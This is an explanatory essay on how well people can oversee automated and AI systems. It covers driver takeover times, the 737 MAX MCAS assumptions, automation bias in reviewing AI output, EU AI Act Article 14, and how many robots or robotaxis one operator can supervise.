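The average driver travels 91 metres before her first input and needs 160 metres in all to stop, so with a five-second warning she stops just short of the obstacle. About a third of drivers don't stop in time. Some of them might steer around it, and real drivers would hurry more with five seconds than with ten, so the table probably exaggerates the differences between its rows. The last column also optimistically assumes that every driver's first input is full braking.

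Conditions that slow the average driver tend to delay the slowest drivers even more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times. Suppose a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the mean, as in their comparison, and the standard deviation grows in proportion. The mean then rises by about half, but the share of drivers who take longer than seven seconds rises from 1.8% to about 9%, and the share who take longer than ten seconds rises from 0.3% to 2.2%.

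A smooth curve of takeover times cannot account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Under the curve in this example, only one takeover in 100,000 would take longer than about 21 seconds, but a sleeping driver might not respond for minutes. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to predict crashes or to set a safe time budget.

Giving everyone a very long warning has a drawback too, because a request that comes long before any visible problem can look like a false alarm, and a driver may ignore it. Yet older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. According to Liang and colleagues, the fixed time budgets that researchers recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers tested different situations and judged success differently. Liang and colleagues would like the car to adapt the warning to the driver and the situation, giving the driver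 slightly more time than she needs. The car would have to estimate that time before the driver has done anything, and the estimate is most likely to be wrong for the unusually slow drivers who need the warning most. Where the car can detect a problem far enough ahead, a warning that is too long seems safer than one that is too short.

### Ten seconds in the rules

Regulators have had to choose how long drivers get to take back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways without the driver's supervision. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h.

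When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" and switches off films or other entertainment on the car's displays. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. Normally it must keep driving for at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins this manoeuvre.

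Ten seconds is longer than almost all the average takeover times in the experiments, and enough for most people to learn roughly where the other cars are. In the lognormal example, about 27 drivers in 10,000 would still not have responded by then. The car would begin to stop for them, so a slow response wouldn't by itself cause a crash. This fallback protects people more than the ten seconds do. If the driver were the only safeguard, engineers would have to plan for all 27 of those drivers.

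At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, normally the maximum for this manoeuvre under the regulation, takes another 163 metres and nine seconds. Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before reaching it, which means more than half a kilometre ahead unless the car slows down while waiting.

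The driver doesn't always get ten seconds. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin stopping immediately. If something suddenly blocks the road, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, even if it has only just asked the driver to take over. The driver can also end the period early by taking the wheel and steering or braking, whether or not she has understood the traffic.

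The car monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls to check that the driver is able to take over. At least two of these signs must have indicated within the last 30 seconds that she is available. These checks should catch a sleeping driver, but they may miss one absorbed in a film, who also blinks and moves her head. Stopping is also risky, because a car that can't change lanes safely may end up stationary in a motorway lane.

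Few European drivers will now have to take back control from a level 3 system, because Mercedes and BMW both left the option out of their revised flagship saloons in 2026. Mercedes had introduced its system in 2022 and BMW in March 2024. BMW's worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h, and cost €6,000, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) cites limited usefulness and frequent deactivation, and reports that Stellantis had shelved its own system in 2025. In November, Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported that BMW still blamed weak demand but was continuing development. WardsAuto describes a future Mercedes system that would work at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), the regulation's limit.

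None of these companies gave slow takeovers as its reason, but the commercial problem is connected to them. A low speed limit makes a takeover easier, since a car at 60 km/h covers only 167 metres in ten seconds, but it also restricts the system to traffic jams. If the system keeps handing control back, the driver has little time for other activities, such as watching a film.

### "Immediate" action on the Boeing 737 MAX

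Aircraft designers also make assumptions about how people will respond. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that reading was falsely high, the software pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS acted again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two other switches.

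In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser, pilots would easily recognise the movement and take "immediate action" against it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that this phrase comes from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. Engineers cannot compare "immediate" with measured response times because it does not specify a number of seconds. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it left out the other effects of a faulty sensor, including warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and the shaking of the control column that warns of a stall.

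On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. A faulty sensor reading had activated MCAS on both flights.

In about the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, although not fully at the end. On the Ethiopian flight, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about three seconds after it ended. He countered the next one fully, and the crew then apparently turned off the stabiliser motor. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Judging by the flight data, the motor was on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose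 down once more, and the aircraft dived.

Both crews took over by the measure used in driving experiments, since they made deliberate inputs against the machine. But they had no quick way to tell which of several alarms mattered and which procedure would end the problem. Another Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several movements before the captain turned off the motor. He turned it on again, saw the problem return, turned it off and flew the rest of the way with manual trim. So recovery was possible, but even this crew didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

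The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. It noted a similarity to Air France 447, whose crew also received a series of messages that didn't lead them to the cause. When it published the report, the NTSB said it was not analysing the pilots' actions, which was a matter for the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

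In a September 2019 report, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to take account of every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The FAA and the industry had reported in 2002 that the existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The guidance that allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond immediately was still in use when the NTSB wrote its report.

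## Can a person tell when the machine is wrong?

The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft could feel the nose going down, but many supervisors get no such signal. Suppose software reads X-rays of injured wrists and reports "fracture" or "no fracture", and a radiographer checks the reports. The wrong reports look the same as the right ones. She has the authority, time and means to reverse any report, but she has effective control only if she reverses the wrong ones and leaves the right ones alone.

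### When review improves accuracy

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well a person can tell when a machine is wrong. The signal is a machine error. A hit is an error that the reviewer corrects, and a false alarm is an accurate report that she reverses. Both rates matter, because a reviewer who reversed every report would correct every error without being able to tell which reports were wrong.

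Suppose the machine is right with probability p, and the reviewer corrects a share h of its errors and wrongly reverses a share f of its correct reports. The final reports are right if the machine was right and she left them alone, or if it was wrong and she corrected them:

accuracy after review = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

Without her, the accuracy is p. Subtracting p gives the difference she makes:

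change = h(1 − p) − fp

Review therefore raises accuracy only if h(1 − p) > fp, or equivalently, h/f > p/(1 − p). The table applies this to 1,000 reports and a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors (h = 0.40) and wrongly reverses 3% of correct reports (f = 0.03).

| | Machine right 95% of the time | Machine right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 20 | 4 |
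| Errors she adds | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Accuracy after review | 94.15% | 96.43% |
| h/f needed to break even | 19 | 99 |

Her h/f is about 13, so she improves on a machine only if it is right less than about 93% of the time. To correct 40% of the 99% machine's errors without lowering overall accuracy, she could wrongly reverse no more than 4 in 1,000 of its correct reports. In practice h and f would probably change with the machine, because a better machine's remaining errors may be harder to spot and she may challenge it less often.

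She could do better by reversing fewer reports. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell errors from correct outputs, from her criterion, meaning how much evidence she wants before she acts. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that she can't tell the two apart at all. The radiographer's is about 1.6. If she kept that sensitivity but demanded more evidence, she could correct 16% of errors while wrongly reversing only 0.4% of correct reports. With the 95% machine, she would then correct 8 errors and add about 4, which raises accuracy to 95.4%. That is close to the best she can do. With the 99% machine, the best criterion would have her correct about one error in every 4,500 reports.

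*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes this method for testing how well people check AI-assisted work, and notes that a test item with only a few errors gives unreliable rates. Ordinary work has the same problem. A thousand reports from the 99% accurate machine contain ten errors. If the radiographer corrects four of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so her employer may not know whether she is helping.

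### When a poor reviewer is worth having

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a missed fracture may do far more harm than a needless second scan. Suppose the radiographer reviews only the wrists that the software has cleared, so that p is the share of these that really are unbroken. If a missed fracture costs k times as much as a needless scan, she is worth having when

k × h(1 − p) > fp + r

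where r is the cost of reviewing one X-ray, again measured in needless scans. Leaving r aside, the reviewer in the table is worth having with the 95% machine if k is more than 1.4, and with the 99% machine if k is more than 7.4.

The cost of her time can change the answer. Suppose k is 20 and each review costs a tenth as much as a scan. For every 1,000 wrists the 95% machine clears, her reviews prevent harm worth 400 scans and cost as much as 128.5 scans. With the 99% machine, they prevent harm worth 80 scans and cost as much as 129.7, so the hospital would do better to use her elsewhere.

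When the stakes are high, a reviewer can also look useful even if she has no ability to find errors. If she ordered scans at random, h would equal f, and with the 95% machine her scans would still be worth ordering once k passed 19. But scanning everyone would then be better still, and would not require her judgement. The argument also depends on having a cheap and safe alternative, as a second scan usually is. The operator at the air-defence console has no such alternative, since an abort may let a missile through.

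### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its silence, over other available evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task. All of the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event more often than students who had only the gauges. Researchers call these misses errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, doing what it recommended even though the gauges contradicted it.

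Errors of omission resemble the complacency of a supervisor who stops checking. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and reported that training and instructions do not prevent it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns below are a rough calculation that applies the study's percentages to those 40 mammograms, not a result from the study.

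| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Errors corrected | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

By this calculation, the most experienced radiologists barely improved on the suggestions, and the other two groups made the results worse. The suggestions were right only 70% of the time, so they should have been easy to improve on. The experiment measured how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, and they might respond differently to a product that makes fewer errors.

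Chatbots now give physicians an argument in fluent prose instead of a category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice.

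Both groups received advice, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline.

The bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own work. Some of the bias in published studies may therefore come from participants who had no reason to check the machine's answers. That can't explain the result in Pakistan, where the participants were physicians diagnosing illness, although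 no real patient was at risk.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would catch a mistake, because similar notes don't show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

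### False alarms and disuse

People can also rely on a machine too little, which researchers call disuse. Frequent false alarms are a common cause, and even a good alarm produces many of them when the problem it detects is rare. Suppose a hospital monitor detects a dangerous heart rhythm 90% of the time and sounds by mistake in 5% of checks on a normal heart. If the rhythm is present in one check in 1,000, then 10,000 checks will produce 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones. A nurse who runs to every alarm will find nothing wrong 98 times out of 100. She will reasonably start to finish other tasks before responding, which will make her late for the real alarms.

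An organisation can do the same thing on a larger scale. At Guam, the FAA had blocked most of a radar system's warnings about aircraft flying too low, because so many were needless. In August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to the airport, killing 228 people. The NTSB listed the blocked warnings as a contributing factor.

The usual remedy for both misuse and disuse is trust calibration, matching a person's trust to the machine's reliability. Lee and See made the case for it in an influential 2004 review. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't by itself give people control. A radiographer who knows that the software is right 95% of the time still doesn't know which 5% of its reports are wrong. If that is all she knows, she will be most accurate if she accepts every report.

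*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed how well people separate good advice from bad, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood that someone would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

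In these disagreements, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice but also 66% of the right advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4. They mostly stuck to their own opinions, whereas the mammogram readers mostly followed the suggestion. Both groups had trouble telling when the AI was wrong. Whether people follow the advice may depend on whether they have already made up their minds when they see it.

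### Do people and AI do better together?

The main benchmark on this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

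Combinations did gain when people were better than the AI to begin with (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for three different tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
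| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To raise accuracy on the birds from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they overrode any correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another reason for the pattern, based on the review formula, is that a less accurate machine leaves more errors to correct and fewer correct answers to spoil.

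Most of these experiments predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using software agents to search, read and calculate.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers, all on generative AI |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
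| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| When the AI explains itself | No significant difference | Larger gain over people alone |
| When people and AI do different parts of the task | No significant difference, but very few experiments | Better results on both comparisons |

The main finding held after the technology changed. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone is less secure, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis included the AI working alone. The results on explanations and divided work are associations, and the experiments that used either may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked the software agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

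The finding on divided work is still the most useful one for designers. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which people do badly when the AI is better than they are. If people do a separate part of the task instead, they don't have to detect errors in work they couldn't have done as well themselves.

### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

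If a person must review the output, designers can try to make its errors easier to see. The most common idea is to have the machine explain its answer. An explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong, and a language model can write fluent explanations for both. Lou and colleagues note that many outputs of software agents, such as plans, have no single correct version, so a person has to judge whether they are suitable as well as whether they are true.

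*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased over-reliance on the machine, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than working it out. If software concludes that a lease forbids subletting and quotes the clause, the tenant can check by reading the clause. But if its explanation for diagnosing a broken wrist is "a subtle irregularity", the radiographer still has to study the X-ray as carefully as before.

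*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats on physicians diagnosing radiology cases. When GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step, their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, according to the figures in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. The gain was 5.0 points with its standard answer and 2.5 with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither was clearly different from zero. The form of an explanation therefore matters, but higher accuracy doesn't prove that physicians became better at catching errors, because accuracy also rises if an explanation persuades them to accept correct answers more often.

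Another option is to display how confident the machine is. This helps if its confidence falls when it is wrong, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that such an AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one whose confidence is less informative. Suppose one machine is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and equally confident in all of them. Another is right in only 920, but it marks 100 cases as doubtful, and these include 60 of its 80 errors. If a person decides the doubtful cases herself and gets 80 of them right, she and the machine together are right in 960.

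In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect of confidence displays, but a later trial was more encouraging. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Physicians who also saw the chatbot's general accuracy, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other language models, so those models did some of the error detection. The traffic light would help much less with a mistake that all three shared.

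A designer can also ask for the person's judgement before showing her the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It is less clear whether this improves decisions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to an ordinary chatbot didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then built a chatbot that compared its own analysis with the clinician's, and tested it with 70 American clinicians. The clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they saw it first.

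Chance could easily explain the difference between 82% and 85%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The AI alone scored about 90%, so deferring to it usually helped, and deciding first might look better if the AI's advice were worse. The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where clinicians answered first, its supposedly independent list contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

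Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and that a second person break the tie if they disagree. In calculations on each of the ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

But the method corrects fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The method's gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. By the study's averages, the AI and the first person disagree in about 34 of every 100 cases. The tie-breaker settles 21 of these correctly and people with advice settle 17 or 18, but always siding with the AI would also settle 21. The method is better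 suited to an organisation that wants accuracy than to one that employs people mainly to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias.

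Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company could install hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if already in use.

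Critics think the law relies on an ability to oversee algorithms that people may not have. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, who argues that oversight rules assume people have this ability and then make flawed algorithms look respectable. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the economist Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

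Laux and Ruschemeier make more specific objections. A provider might treat the duty to enable awareness as a duty to print a warning. The duty falls on the provider, but the organisation using the system controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Proving a breach would be hard, because one bad decision doesn't establish a bias, and in matters such as fair hiring people may disagree about which decision was correct. Warnings could also make overseers reject too many correct outputs.

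They also give a more favourable reading. Because Article 14 requires effective oversight, a court could ask whether the provider's measures worked, not just whether a warning existed. Article 26 also requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators may also have decided to accept that overseers will sometimes wrongly reject the system's output, so that decisions stay in human hands. Weighing the harms supports this choice where a wrongful override does little harm, but not where it denies someone a loan or a treatment.

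One provision requires much more than awareness. Before anyone acts on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, two competent people must normally verify it separately. If each would catch 40% of false matches and wrongly reject 3% of true ones, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 64% and wrongly reject about 6%. The extra wrong rejections are worth accepting if a false match could get an innocent person jailed. But the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

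The evidence favours the demanding interpretation of Article 14. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored lower when the advice was wrong, so a warning on a screen is unlikely to be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators would require anything so expensive. Such a test could mix known errors into an overseer's normal work and count how many she corrects. It would also have to count the correct outputs she overrides, because otherwise a provider could pass by making her suspicious of everything.

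## How many machines can one person control?

Checking one machine properly can take all of a person's attention, and many supervisors are now responsible for several. While a supervisor checks one machine, the others keep running unsupervised. Her control over each machine depends on how soon it needs attention, how long she spends on it and how many others are waiting.

### Fan-out

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to estimate how many similar robots one operator can run, a number they called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains the two times that fan-out depends on. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long she needs to deal with the robot when she returns.

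fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. While it searches, she can deal with 10 other drones, so she can run 11 in all.

She can reach 11 only if each drone calls just as she finishes with the previous one. In practice, some drones call while she is busy, and others need her before she notices. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time (WT), during which a machine needs attention but isn't getting it:

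fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 20 seconds on average, the operator can run 300/(30 + 20) + 1 = 7.

### When several machines call at once

Waiting time depends on the size of the fleet, because every extra drone lengthens the queue. Suppose the drones call at random, after 300 seconds on average, and the operator deals with them in order, taking 30 seconds on average. Standard queueing theory then gives these results:

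| | 7 drones | 11 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her time the operator is busy | 59% | 84% |
| Calls she answers at once | 48% | 21% |
| Average wait | 25 s | 64 s |
| Calls that wait more than a minute | 16% | 42% |
| Wait for the last drone if all call together | 3 min | 5 min |

When one person operates 11 drones, four calls in five have to wait, even though she is free for 16% of her shift. An employer who looked only at her free time might give her a twelfth. The average wait is also a poor guide to safety. If a drone will hit something a minute after it calls, the operator of seven drones will be too late about one time in six, even though calls wait only 25 seconds on average. The takeover buffer has to cover the wait as well as the takeover itself.

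In every row except the last, the calls are assumed to be independent. But a storm, a jammed satellite signal or a faulty software update can make every drone call within the same minute. An operator who copes easily on an ordinary day may then respond to most of the drones too late.

### What operators manage in experiments

Olsen and Wood asked people to assign goals to simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. In earlier work cited by *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, operators commanded 8 to 12 robots. These numbers depend heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found some tasks in which performance never levelled off.

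A robot that can plan needs less attention. *Plan or not* (2014) tested this in a search-and-rescue task during which participants also solved puzzles. The fan-out was 1.66 when the robot couldn't plan and 2.30 when it could. Fan-out is one divided by the share of a person's time that a robot takes up, so that share fell from about 60% to 43%. Participants also did better on the puzzles. Two planning robots would still have left them little time for anything else.

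Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how many simulated missiles one person could supervise by having 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 of them in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the queueing example can manage seven drones but not 11.

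Machines can also succeed less often when they share one person's attention. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided simulated robots that had to push objects aside to reach a target. Guiding four at once cut the maximum time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25. But the system waited an average of 15 seconds for her input, and the robots succeeded less often than with her full attention.

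Estimates based on averages can look much better than this. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot arm needed rescuing while it practised tasks such as handling a test tube, and calculated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one person's time, depending on the task. By the simple formula, one person could run more than 30 robots even on the most demanding task. However, nobody in the study supervised ten robots. The paper also warns that these averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long a robot could wait for help.

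Estimates of interaction time must also include the time a pilot needs to understand the situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drones that inspect sites, timed pilots in trial runs before choosing fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Taking manual control of a drone lasted about 33 seconds, and the researchers added five seconds for situation awareness. Each drone needed some kind of attention every 263 seconds on average. If every interaction took the full 38 seconds, one pilot could handle about seven drones. But five seconds may be too little, because people watching clips of motorway traffic needed about seven seconds just to count the cars.

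More machines also make the work feel harder. In *From One to Many* (2024), people who dealt only with the active robots in a swarm found the task more difficult, and felt more aroused, when more robots were active. Adding a second operator can help, but the two must agree on who looks after what. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), a study of 28 people working with eight real robots, concluded that some overlap between operators' responsibilities may be better than strict specialisation because it gives them flexibility.

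### Robotaxis and help on request

Robotaxi companies have far exceeded these numbers because their staff don't have to watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question that any free agent with the right training can answer. The software then accepts or rejects the advice. Sharing one pool of agents shortens waits, because a car waits only when every suitable agent is busy.

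Seven companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, and the table draws on those letters. In one of them, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) states that a driverless Aurora truck will pull over safely if nobody answers its request.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Staffing and response |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise and suggest paths. Some can also prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. | About 70 on duty; an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average |
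| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Staff work through a queue of requests |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | The company can add staff or offer fewer cars when staff are stretched |
| Aurora | Advise trucks | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices | A ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, so outsiders can't calculate the fan-out. If each answer took 20 seconds of an agent's time, each car would have to drive for at least 14 minutes between questions for one agent to cover 43 cars. The real load may be lighter, because Waymo says in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers.

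A remote agent who joins for a few seconds has little time to understand the scene. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had said their cars would reject unsafe advice.

Help on request also works only if the car detects that it needs help. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a California freeway. The state then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). If a car's software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, the car won't request help, and no agent is watching. The whole fleet can share such a fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that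 by the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed lanes and police hand signals.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a light that is out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

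Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., questions began to arrive much faster than usual. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although ordinary traffic caused some of these.

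A small change in neglect time can produce a backlog like this. Suppose each car sent a question every two minutes instead of every 14, and each answer took 20 seconds. One agent could then cover only seven cars instead of 43. If all 829 cars were on the road together, they would occupy nearly 120 agents, even with no allowance for waiting.

The city's emergency services had to queue as well. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Stanford CIS noted that some of the cars also blocked each other, so agents might have had to move them in a particular order, which a queue that handles each call separately doesn't allow for.

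The engineer Philip Koopman called it an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as trouble started. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This lengthens the neglect time instead of adding staff and should prevent the same backlog, but the cars also cross more dark junctions without human confirmation.

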